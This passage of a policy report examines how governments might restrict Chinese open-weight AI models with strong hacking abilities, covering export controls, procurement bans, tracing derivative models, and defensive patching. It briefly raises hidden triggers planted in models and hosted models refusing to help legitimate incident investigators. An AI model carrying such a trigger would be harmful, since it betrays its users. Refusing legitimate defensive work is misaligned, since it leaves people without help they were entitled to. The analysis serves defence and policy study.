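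These are proposals, but they are no longer discussed only in law faculties. By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining the tiered approach to a national audience.

China also has strong reasons to keep publishing its models. Cheung and Wang argue that open release makes up for scarce computing power, since developers around the world improve the models at their own expense. Open release also gives Chinese chipmakers real models to design for and spreads Chinese technical standards to developing countries. It helps companies that foreigners distrust, too. A product director at Z.ai said that Americans would not accept its hosted service, so the company had to publish its models to enter that market.

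National security is an argument both for and against open models. Users need a model's weights to run it offline on secret data, so Chinese officials see open models as protection against a foreign supplier that might cut them off. The American order in June must have strengthened that view.

A senior engineer at Z.ai gave Cheung and Wang another reason to consider Chinese publication harmless. The engineer said that few people have enough computing power to threaten China with a published model, and that the one country that does, the United States, already has better models. Some in Washington say that American restraint is useless because China will publish its models. Neither argument covers the criminals and smaller states that could not build such a model but can rent the machines to run one.

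Webster thinks Beijing might change its mind if hacking threatened Chinese interests, or if someone demonstrated that a model helps to make a biological weapon. He doubts that officials fear dissidents with AI, because China already watches its internet closely. He also notes that a country a few months behind can see what goes wrong in America first and block a release in time. This works only if the danger becomes visible within those months. The American models with the strongest hacking capabilities went mainly to vetted users, so the first serious misuse may come only after a Chinese company has published an equivalent.

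Mark Witzke, who studies technology policy at the University of California San Diego, thinks China may eventually decide, as the United States did, that such models are too dangerous to release (Shen 2026). Chinese companies have published GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro since his view was reported in July, so officials either had not reached that conclusion or had not acted on it.

Graylin and Rosenwasser go too far the other way when they say that China has shown restraint all along. They are right that China has regulated AI for years, and that developers had registered more than 700 models with the authorities by the end of 2025. But those rules mainly govern public services inside China, and they did not stop Moonshot from publishing a model that would write exploits for anyone.

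### China's draft export catalogue

On 16 October, eight days before Moonshot's announcement, the Chinese government published its first concrete proposal. The commerce and science ministries want to add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or restricted. Deccan Chronicle's *China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports* (2026) lists AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code among the 14 whose export China would ban outright. Mutation here means rewriting malware so that security software no longer recognises it. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), the draft would restrict but not ban the export of technology for AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities.

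Although this goes further on paper than the American order, which named two models but no type of technology, it has wide exemptions.

| How someone abroad might obtain the capability | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| A Chinese company transfers technology for generating or mutating malicious code | Ban |
| A Chinese company transfers technology for finding flaws with AI | Restriction |
| A customer uses a Chinese language model through an app, website or programming interface | Outside the controls on language models |
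| Someone downloads weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| A Chinese company publishes the weights of a new model | Unclear, with automatic licences possible for open-source exports |

Beijing says that its controls on exporting language models don't cover foreigners' use of hosted models, whereas Washington treated such use as an export. A foreign attacker could keep using a Chinese hosted model unless the developer stopped them. The exemption makes commercial sense because the developer keeps its income and the customer never receives the technology.

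Future open-weight releases matter most for the gap, and the draft is least clear about them. It does not cover technology that has already entered the public domain through open source. The ministry could forbid the first upload of a new model if that counts as an export, but otherwise a company could remove a model from the controls by publishing it. Yicai Global reports that exports involving open-source AI could qualify for automatic licensing, which suggests that the ministry does not want to stop most releases.

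It is also unclear whether a general-purpose model counts as malicious-code technology. K3.1 Pro can write exploits, but Moonshot sells it as a programming and office assistant. The ministry could reasonably decide that the item covers only tools built for making malware, which would exclude every Chinese model that foreign governments are worried about.

Stopping hackers was only one of the drafters' aims. The ministry mentions the danger to critical infrastructure, defence companies and government systems. But Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes Cui Fan, a Chinese trade professor, who says the catalogue helps to stop advanced technology from being "cherry-picked" by foreigners. The ban also covers models trained on sensitive national data and agents that serve China's defence and core government work, which protects Chinese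 secrets but would do little to protect a hospital in Manchester from hackers.

As drafted, the catalogue leaves most of the gap open. It could stop a Chinese company from selling malware-writing technology to a foreign buyer, but a buyer who can download K3.1 Pro may not need that technology. Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, and the ministry took comments until 15 November, but neither step kept Moonshot from publishing its weights.

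The draft still weakens the claim that China will never restrain itself. CNAS sees it as a possible shift away from Beijing's long support for open weights, and officials could narrow the open-source exemption in the final version without a new law. For example, they could require a hacking test before a company first publishes a model, and refuse permission if the model scores above a set limit. That would lengthen L for every other country too, even if none of them restricted Chinese models.

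## Whether restrictions on foreign models can be enforced

Neither the US nor the Chinese government stopped Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a government that objects to the model can now act only on the people who run it, host it or build on it. It can inspect its own laptops and make contractors answer questions, but it cannot practically inspect every private server in the country. Breaches therefore become harder to find with each step from a ban on government devices towards a ban on everyone.

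### Government devices

A government can decide what runs on its own machines without regulating anyone else. In the United States, federal law lets the Department of Homeland Security order civilian agencies to remove a product it considers a security risk. Its October 2026 order against DeepSeek covers those agencies. The armed forces have a separate rule, Section 1532 of the 2026 defence authorisation act, which became law in December 2025. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, the defence secretary had 30 days to issue guidance on removing "covered" AI from the defence department's systems and devices.

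Breaches are fairly easy to find when the product is an app or a website. An agency's IT staff can list what is installed on its laptops and block DeepSeek's addresses. But they will miss an employee who uses DeepSeek on a private phone, or a commercial product with a Chinese model inside it.

Several American states and allied countries had blocked DeepSeek on government devices by May 2025, according to *Cassidy, Rosen Introduce Legislation to Protect Sensitive Federal Data from DeepSeek* (2025), from Senator Bill Cassidy's office. Other governments chose quite different targets.

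| Government | Legal footing | Who had to comply | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, February 2025 | Security direction to government bodies | Federal departments and agencies | DeepSeek's apps, products and web services on government systems |
| Taiwan, early 2025 | Government information-security rules | Agencies, state schools, state-owned companies and critical infrastructure | Use of DeepSeek's service at work |
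| South Korea, February 2025 | Privacy law, plus separate decisions by ministries | DeepSeek, and staff at several ministries | New downloads of the app, for about ten weeks, and access from ministry computers |
| Italy, January 2025 | Privacy law | DeepSeek | Processing of Italian users' personal data |

Taiwan's ban covers the most organisations because it includes companies that run essential services. Italy and South Korea protected ordinary users as well as officials, but only from DeepSeek's handling of their data. The Italian order therefore does not affect a company that runs R1 on its own server. None of the four governments stopped private companies in general from downloading and using the weights.

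### The No Adversarial AI Act

The No Adversarial AI Act would set one purchasing rule for the whole US federal government. Senators Rick Scott, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced it in June 2025. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House select committee on China, sponsored a House version with the same main provisions. Under the U.S. Senate's *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025), the process would run as follows:

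1. Within 60 days of the law taking effect, the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body that assesses risks in government purchasing, lists any AI that a foreign adversary produced or developed.
2. Within 90 days, the head of each agency reviews the listed AI and considers excluding or removing it. At a minimum, the agency must use an existing law for turning away suppliers that pose a supply-chain risk.
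3. Within 180 days, the White House budget office publishes the list. The council then updates it at least every 180 days.
4. An agency head may approve an exception for scientific research, for testing and analysis, for counterterrorism or counterintelligence, or to protect a critical function. The agency must notify the budget office and Congress in writing.
5. The owner of a listed product can ask for its removal by certifying, with evidence, that no foreign adversary produced or developed it. The council must check the evidence and agree.

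Removal from the list depends only on a product's origin, so Qwen would stay on it even if Alibaba passed every government security test. The duty on agencies is also weaker than the bill's title suggests, since they must only "review and consider" exclusion and could then keep the product.

Under the bill's timetable, a supplier could also lose business for up to three months because of a list it couldn't read. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, agencies would have to finish their reviews by 1 April, but the public might not see the list until 30 June. Updating the list twice a year would be slow for individual models. Moonshot published Kimi K3 in late July 2026 and planned to release K3.1 Pro's weights by early November. The council could avoid this problem by listing everything a company makes.

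A more serious gap is that restrictions may not cover a foreign model supplied by a domestic company. The clearest example is the U.S. House of Representatives' *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025), which requires agencies to review AI "provided by" a foreign adversary entity. That includes any company based in one of the four countries or at least 20 per cent owned from there. But an agency that uses Alibaba's Qwen through Amazon's Bedrock service gets it from Amazon. A lawyer could argue that Alibaba still provides the model because Alibaba made it. Congress could resolve this by writing "developed or provided by".

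The Senate sent its version to the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. In August 2025 Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, offered the text as an amendment to the 2026 defence bill. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8* (2025) improves the text in one way, by requiring agencies to repeat their reviews every 180 days. Congress enacted the narrower Section 1532 in the 2026 defence act. In November 2026 Moolenaar and his fellow chairman still recommended a ban across the federal government.

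Congress may try again in the next defence act. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of the 2027 bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The House adopted an amendment that would give contractors the military depends on for its operations 72 hours to report any hardware, software or firmware in their networks that is made by or linked to Chinese entities (House Republican Cloakroom, *H.R. 8800*). The Cloakroom's summary does not mention AI models, but a copy of Qwen could reasonably count as software.

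### Contractors and critical infrastructure

Section 1532 already covers more than the government's own machines, since it also bars companies from using covered AI while carrying out contracts for defence or intelligence agencies, according to the law firm Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security*. The provision is aimed mainly at DeepSeek and its parent, the investment firm High Flyer, and extends to successor models and to companies that High Flyer owns, funds or supports. It also applies to AI from companies on certain government watch lists and from any company based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, which brings in the Chinese models Kimi, Qwen and GLM.

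The defence secretary can grant case-by-case waivers for purposes much like the exceptions in the No Adversarial AI Act, but must take steps to reduce the risk.

The government can enforce restrictions on contractors' use of foreign models without searching anyone's servers. Freshfields expects that contractors and subcontractors will have to certify compliance before they win a contract. A false certificate can lead to a case under the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover three times its losses and gives whistle-blowers a share. A programmer who knows that the office coding assistant runs on Kimi then has a financial reason to report it. Whistle-blowers are better at detecting violations than any scanner in common use, but this works only if someone inside the company knows which model it uses.

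The False Claims Act punishes people who knew a claim was false or recklessly ignored the truth. A contractor would have a good defence if it asked its suppliers sensible questions and received a false answer, but a weaker one if it never asked.

Section 1532 covers work done for the contract. Congress's 2018 ban on Huawei equipment went further, stopping agencies from dealing with companies that used the equipment as a substantial part of any system, even outside government work. Under Section 1532, a contractor's marketing department may apparently use Qwen as long as the engineers working on a missile do not. This is much less disruptive, but the company has to keep Qwen out of the contract work.

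A bill that Senators Bill Cassidy and Jacky Rosen introduced in May 2025 would restrict contractors to every federal agency, but only in their use of DeepSeek and successor applications from High Flyer. A rule that names one company is easy to follow, but buyers who want a cheap Chinese model can choose one from another company. A contractor to the Department of Agriculture, for example, could comply with the bill by replacing DeepSeek with Kimi.

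No comparable federal ban covers power companies, water suppliers or hospitals. The House chairmen's proposed bar on high-risk uses in critical infrastructure would need a new law or action by each industry's regulators. Enforcement would be practical for large electricity companies, because regulators already audit their computer security and could add questions about AI models. A small-town water company, though, may have no one on staff who could answer those questions.

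### Tracing Composer 2

A restriction on using foreign models is hard to apply to a product like Cursor's Composer 2, because its maker, Anysphere, did not disclose at launch that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi. Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* reports that Anysphere did advertise that Composer 2 matched leading American systems at a lower price.

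If a defence contractor's programmers had started using Composer 2 on launch day, a compliance officer checking whether it was allowed would have found an American product from an American company, with no mention of China. An identifier in the network traffic revealed the use of Kimi, but it was only a label, which Anysphere could have changed in a few minutes.

Technical checks would not have helped the officer much. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) advises companies to keep an inventory of base models and their modified versions, with the source, licence, hosting location and file hash of each. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. It reliably identifies an exact copy, but changing a single weight changes the hash, so it cannot identify a model that has been trained further. Cursor's customers also never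 received a model file to check.

Someone with both models' weights could recognise a derivative by comparing them, because further training usually leaves many weights close to their starting values. This works for the thousands of Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face, but not for Composer 2, which Anysphere keeps on servers it controls. An outsider can look for other clues, such as how the model splits text into tokens or whether it repeats the base model's odd phrases. These clues justify asking questions but are weaker as proof, because a model distilled from Kimi might share its phrases without containing any of its weights.

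The most dependable evidence comes from licence agreements, invoices and the recollections of engineers. In their April letters, the House committees asked Airbnb and Anysphere why they had chosen Chinese models and what they had discussed with the developers. A contracting agency could demand the same information in advance and make the supplier liable for a false answer. The supplier is the only party certain to know where the model came from, unless it bought the model from someone who did not disclose the origin.

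After learning the truth, the officer would still have to decide whether Section 1532 covers Composer 2. The section concerns AI developed by companies in the covered countries. Moonshot developed Kimi, but Anysphere developed Composer 2, using about three-quarters of the total computing power, according to Cursor. Freshfields describes the clause on successor models as applying only to DeepSeek and High Flyer. It advises looking into an AI system's origins as well as its ownership, and a careful contractor would probably avoid Composer 2 or ask for a waiver. A court might nevertheless decide that an American company had developed Composer 2.

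Legislators could remove the doubt by covering any model that started from a listed model's weights. That rule is clear, and an inspector with access to the files can check compliance. A rule that also covered models trained on a Chinese model's answers would be much harder to enforce, because those answers look like any other text once mixed into the training data. It might also apply to some American developers, if China's commerce ministry is right that several have distilled Chinese models.

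### Liability for companies that host the models

A rule for companies that host AI models would reach far more users than a rule for contractors, because most companies can't run the largest models themselves. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 the White House considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach.

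Breaches would have been easy to find, because hosts advertise the models they offer. But nobody can guarantee that a large model has no hidden trigger, so complying would have been nearly impossible. The order would therefore have worked as a ban for legally cautious hosts. Its legal basis is less clear, because a president can attach conditions to government contracts or use emergency economic powers, but giving victims a new right to sue generally takes an act of Congress.

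Liability would also affect hosts unevenly. Let m be a host's yearly profit from Chinese models, C the damages it could actually be made to pay for a breach, and q the yearly chance of one. The host loses money by offering the models if

q > m ÷ C

For example, a large cloud company that earns $20 million from hosting Chinese models and could have to pay $1 billion should stop hosting them if it thinks the chance of having to pay is above 2 per cent. A small host that earns $1 million and has only $5 million to lose can continue until the chance reaches 20 per cent, because bankruptcy limits what it can pay. The rule would push Chinese models from the hosts best able to secure them towards companies with less to lose. Requiring every host to carry insurance would reduce this problem.

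The administration considered other measures in 2025. The Commerce Department discussed adding several Chinese laboratories to the Entity List and drafted rules against Chinese open-weight models under its power to protect domestic supply chains. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office discussed an advisory to discourage companies from using the models. Officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation stopped all these efforts.

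Kimi K3 revived the efforts in July 2026, after some of those officials, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, replied publicly that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. An anonymous person close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, those laboratories or their allies brought it a proposal to ban open-source models. However, OpenAI signed the July letter against premature restrictions.

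The White House then tried to separate its complaint about China from its policy on open models. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that, in the week of Moonshot's dispute with Washington, the White House defended open-weight development while accusing the company of copying Anthropic's technology through distillation. In August the White House agreed a framework for voluntary government review of closed models, with a provision that nothing in the framework restricts open models after their release. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that restrictions on Chinese models were "an access and procurement fight" being negotiated separately.

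Events since then fit his description. An advisory did appear in September, but it concerned distillation and was addressed mainly to American developers. The October order removed DeepSeek from civilian agencies. No hosting-liability order is known to have followed. A source familiar with the discussions had predicted in July that the pressure would come through purchasing rules, threats of listing and public campaigns against American companies that use Chinese models. Airbnb has already faced such pressure. It broke no rule but has had to explain its customer service software to two congressional committees.

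### The Entity List

The Commerce Department can put a foreign company on the Entity List if officials judge that it threatens American security or foreign policy. Exporters must then get a licence to supply it, which is seldom easy. The department uses shipping records, inspections and tips to look for breaches.

In 2025, an interagency committee approved blacklisting DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. A listing normally follows such an approval, but Stan (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the administration held off to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. A senior State Department official had said in 2025 that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations, so the delay seems to reflect diplomacy more than doubts about the evidence. Zhou found that, as of mid-October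 2026, Washington had not blacklisted any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation either.

Listing DeepSeek would control what Americans send to the company, and someone who downloads its published weights sends it nothing of value. Axios therefore overstates the direct legal effect when it describes a listing as effectively cutting off Americans' access to the developer's models unless they have a licence. A listing might still deter banks and cloud companies from any dealings with DeepSeek, including harmless ones.

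Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025 and has since released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, both of which Americans could download. The listing may have made Z.ai's work more expensive or delayed GLM-5.3, but it did not stop the company from developing a dangerous model or giving it away.

### Where export controls can still work

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Lawfare), Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but that export controls can still work if officials apply them at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a place where something scarce has to pass through a few hands. Published weights have none because every copy works as well as the original. The argument is more promising for the chips needed to train the next model, which few companies can make and which can't be copied the way weights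 can.

American export law also has a gap for published weights. The regulations generally do not apply to technology or software that has been "published", meaning made available to the public with no limits on sharing it further. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a control on the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but kept this exclusion. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that many open-weight models would escape the control, depending on their licences. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the website LessWrong, criticises the rule for controlling certain closed models while leaving most open development alone. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025.

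The reference to licences could become important because Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosts to negotiate a separate agreement. If a licence restricts who may pass a model on, lawyers could dispute whether the model counts as published. Showing that it does not would achieve little against Chinese models. Washington could then stop an American website from sending Kimi abroad, but people abroad could still get it from a Chinese website.

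Controls on computing power avoid this problem, but Chinese companies can get around some of them. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese developer can rent them in a data centre in Malaysia. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against this practice, which took effect at once. KSL's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, a report from the Associated Press, describes two main requirements. Overseas data centres that serve companies from countries including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba must identify their end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion, need additional licences, which officials will grant or refuse case by case.

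The licensing requirement has a familiar legal basis because it covers the sale of physical chips. Legal authority over remote use of chips has been less certain, and a bill to extend export controls to it has passed only the House. The department still has strong practical leverage over foreign data centres, since an operator that refuses to identify its customers may have trouble buying more chips.

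Officials still have to identify the real customer, who may not be the one named on the contract. They suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that supplies computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia, of diverting Nvidia's chips to China. A developer can also rent computing power through a front company, much as Chinese laboratories allegedly bought access to American models through resellers. However, training a leading model takes thousands of chips for weeks, so its developer is harder to hide than the holder of a chatbot account.

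The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effects. If it works, the next Chinese models will be weaker or arrive later.

### A ban on import or use

A general ban would apply to everyone in the country. Senator Josh Hawley proposed one in January 2025. His bill would have banned imports of AI technology developed in China, and violators would have faced the criminal penalties in export-control law. Congress has not passed it. The Commerce Department could try to achieve a similar result with its existing power to block technology transactions with foreign adversaries, which it used in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky.

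When the US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky antivirus software, it prohibited new sales and, soon afterwards, updates. It did not need to penalise people who kept the program on their computers, because antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates. Withholding updates would not have the same effect on an AI model, because a downloaded copy keeps working as well as before.

Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* judges that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce. The size of the largest models helps the authorities less than one might expect. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes, and a company with a connection of one gigabit per second could download it in

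1.4 × 10¹² × 8 ÷ 10⁹ = 11,200 seconds

or a little over three hours. Many Qwen models are hundreds of times smaller and look like any other large download. A government could make American websites remove their copies, but it would have to filter the whole country's internet traffic to block foreign ones, and people could still carry the files on a disk. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether a ban on open-weight models could be implemented at all. For large, law-abiding companies it probably could, because their lawyers would insist on compliance. For private individuals it could not, without searches that few democracies would accept.

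The First Amendment is another obstacle in the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include free-speech protections. American appeals courts have treated source code as speech because programmers use it to communicate ideas. That reasoning applies less naturally to weights, which are billions of numbers that no person can read. However, people use models to get information and opinions, and in 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered communist propaganda from abroad only to Americans who asked for it.

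Vagle's precaution is sensible, because the first lawsuit could end a licensing system that lacks safeguards. In older cases on film censorship, the Supreme Court required a quick decision and made the censor go to court to defend a refusal. Officials deciding on a new model could follow the same procedure with little extra effort.

Supporters of a ban can cite the Supreme Court's January 2025 decision upholding a law that barred app stores and hosting companies from supporting TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. But the Court relied on the data the app collected from 170 million Americans, and a downloaded model collects none for its developer. The government would have to justify a ban on the grounds of hidden triggers, for which public evidence is lacking, or hacking ability, which would apply equally to American models.

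The president's emergency economic powers also do not extend to imports of "informational materials", and judges relied partly on that exception when they blocked the first attempt to ban TikTok in 2020. No court appears to have decided whether model weights qualify. Congress could avoid the question with a new law, though the free-speech objection would remain. Both objections are much weaker against purchasing rules, because a government that declines to buy Qwen leaves everyone else free to download it.

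### Who feels the effect

| Instrument | Lawful users | Developers | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on government devices | Officials at work | Lose some government users | No effect |
| Purchasing and contractor rules | Agencies, contractors and their suppliers | Lose customers, many of whom paid nothing | No effect |
| Rules for critical infrastructure | Operators and perhaps their suppliers | Lose customers | Little effect, unless the banned model itself was a way in |
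| Liability for hosts | Anyone who rents a model from an American host | Lose licence income from large hosts | Must find a careless or foreign host, or buy hardware |
| Entity List | Few directly, though some may be frightened off | Lose American supplies | No effect on existing models |
| Controls on chips and remote access | Foreign data centres and their customers | Slower or costlier training | May wait longer for the next model |
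| General ban | Everyone who obeys it | Lose the American market | Risk an extra criminal charge |

Restrictions are easiest to enforce when the people they cover want something from the government, such as a salary, a contract or a licence to buy chips. Such restrictions suit the risks of dependence and tampering, because the people they protect are also the ones who must comply. A defence agency that fears a trigger in Qwen can largely solve the problem by barring its suppliers from using Qwen, provided the suppliers are truthful about products like Composer 2.

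Cyberattack is different because the attacker and the victim run separate systems. A hospital that bans Chinese models from its offices is still just as exposed to a criminal using K3.1 Pro. The criminal's main weakness is needing powerful hardware, so checking data centres' customers is more useful here than any list of forbidden models. Those checks would have to cover customers who run American models too, and they would miss a state that owns its machines or a gang whose targets are easy enough for a model that runs on a desktop computer.

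## How to defend against a foreign model that is already public

An import rule won't remove a model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro from attackers who already have copies. A government can still make their attacks fail more often, mostly by getting flaws repaired before attackers use them. It can also try to punish the attackers, or a state that shelters them.

### Testing to learn what is coming

The best closed models show roughly what anyone will be able to download later. In July 2026, British testers measured the lag at four to seven months. At that lag, a government that tests a new closed model in January can expect attackers to have something similar between May and August.

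President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 set up such tests in the United States. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models" based on their hacking ability. Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

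Moonshot has little reason to join an American scheme, but American models usually reach a given level of capability first, so they still provide a warning. Officials can test the Chinese model directly once its weights are public, and sometimes sooner, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3.

The order tells agencies to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". This leaves out hospitals and water companies, which need the warnings to prepare for an attack.

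### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, tried to use such a warning to make repairs. About 50 organisations got access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was not available to the public. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among them.

Partners that searched their own code had impressive early results. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

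Open-source software was much harder to fix, because volunteers maintain a lot of it and Anthropic could not repair it for them. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported what it found. Its public count, as of 2 November, covered a year of findings by Mythos Preview and other Claude models (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
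| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, 3,225 of them without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore repaired about one in eight of the reported flaws. Some 4,100 confirmed findings had apparently not reached them. A few of those need no report, because someone else had already found the bug or the maintainers would not consider it a risk, but Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many others.

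Too few people are available to repair the flaws. Serious ones took an average of two weeks each to fix, and some maintainers, already dealing with a flood of worthless AI-written bug reports, asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that used Opus 4.7, a weaker model, on their own code patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Progress in patching seems to have depended more on who was responsible for the code than on how good the model was.

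Outsiders have doubted Anthropic's figures. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost nothing had been patched and that the company withheld the details others would need to check its account. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, went through the public ledger nearly five months into the project. Among the findings that maintainers had also rated, Claude had rated 91.5 per cent as serious, but the maintainers agreed on only 51.3 per cent. The ledger listed 202 repairs, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421.

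Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but anyone can check these discrepancies. He also cites the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, who received five findings from Mythos and judged one to be a real vulnerability. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since Anthropic counts a bug as real even if its maintainer sees no need to fix it. If the maintainers are right about severity, the backlog is less dangerous than it looks, but someone still has to sort through it.

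Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 at about the time of Garrity's check, ending the defenders' head start of almost five months. Even by Anthropic's higher figure, defenders had by then repaired 421 of about 26,000 possible flaws in open-source software. Nobody has shown how many of the rest GLM-5.3 could find. The partners may have made far more repairs to their own products, but Anthropic has not published a total.

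### Who had to wait

The first group given access to Mythos Preview in April included other government agencies but not the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends American civilian agencies and advises banks and power companies, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) reports that CISA got access in June, about two months after the launch, and that the White House had still not told it clearly how to use the model.

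CPO Magazine reports that European officials worried for weeks about being left behind before Anthropic gave access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The governor of the Bank of England said at the end of May that British banks were still waiting for access, according to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools, roughly a thousand times as many as had them. But each new partner is another place from which an account can leak. Cal OES's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's emergency services office, cites reports that three people gained unauthorised access in April.

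Some early partners kept access to Mythos Preview while the US order of June 2026 shut off Mythos 5, according to OODA Loop's *Early Users of Anthropic Mythos Still Have Access After US Order*.

Organisations that no developer has vetted can use a published model for their own defence, as Hugging Face did after the July intrusion into its systems. Its staff had to give a model large numbers of real attack commands and pieces of malicious code, and hosted models refused to help because the providers' filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the staff ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on their own machines instead and did in hours what would usually take days. Running it locally also kept the attackers' data, and the passwords mentioned in it, inside the company.

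Limits on American models still hinder attackers who can't run a strong model themselves, and a provider can lift the limits for defenders it knows. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, therefore went too far when he concluded that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic has a programme that lifts limits for vetted security professionals. But vetting takes time that a company doesn't have during an intrusion, so a security team would do well to install a capable open-weight model before it needs one.

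### Patching speed

Once a maintainer releases a fix, everyone who runs the software has to install it promptly. An attacker can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, and a language model does this quickly.

Most organisations are slow to fix known security flaws, and they are getting slower. CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have already used. CyberScoop reports that more than 13,000 organisations studied by Verizon fully fixed only 26 per cent of those flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

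Attackers got faster. The security company Rapid7 found that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its first use in an attack fell from 61 days to 28.5, according to CSO Online's *Patch windows collapse as time-to-exploit accelerates* (2026). If half of the organisations still exposed install a repair every 43 days, the share still exposed after 28.5 days is

0.5^(28.5 ÷ 43) ≈ 0.63

or 63 per cent. This is a rough comparison, since the two companies studied different flaws, and it is generous to defenders because many never finish the repair.

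SecurityBrief's *Qualys warns attackers exploit flaws before disclosure* (2026) reports that, in data from another company, Qualys, attackers on average used a flaw one day before anyone disclosed it. This figure probably differs from Rapid7's because the two companies counted different flaws. Faster patching can't help the first victims of an undisclosed flaw, and a model that finds new flaws by itself should make such cases more common.

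Nobody can patch everything quickly, so in June CISA (2026) told federal agencies to patch the riskiest flaws first and let others wait. Its directive ranks a flaw by whether the affected machine faces the internet, whether attackers have already used the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. Agencies have three days to deal with the most urgent group. CyberScoop reports that at one large agency CISA analysed, 1 per cent of flaws were in that group and 60 per cent could wait for the next system upgrade.

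Given those proportions, a three-day limit seems achievable for an agency with competent staff. In some cases the agency must also check whether an intruder got in before the repair. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, gave its suppliers until 7 December to adopt matching rules. The directive does not bind private companies, but they can choose to follow it.

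Other precautions work even when no fix exists. Anthropic recommends requiring a second proof of identity at login, turning off unneeded features, and keeping detailed logs. This is old advice, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought ordinary good security would have stopped nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it saw in autumn 2026.

### Checks on people who rent hardware

Companies that rent out computing power could turn away attackers who lack their own machines, or at least identify them. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. The rule would also apply to the companies' foreign resellers, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the rule as a proposal that has not taken effect.

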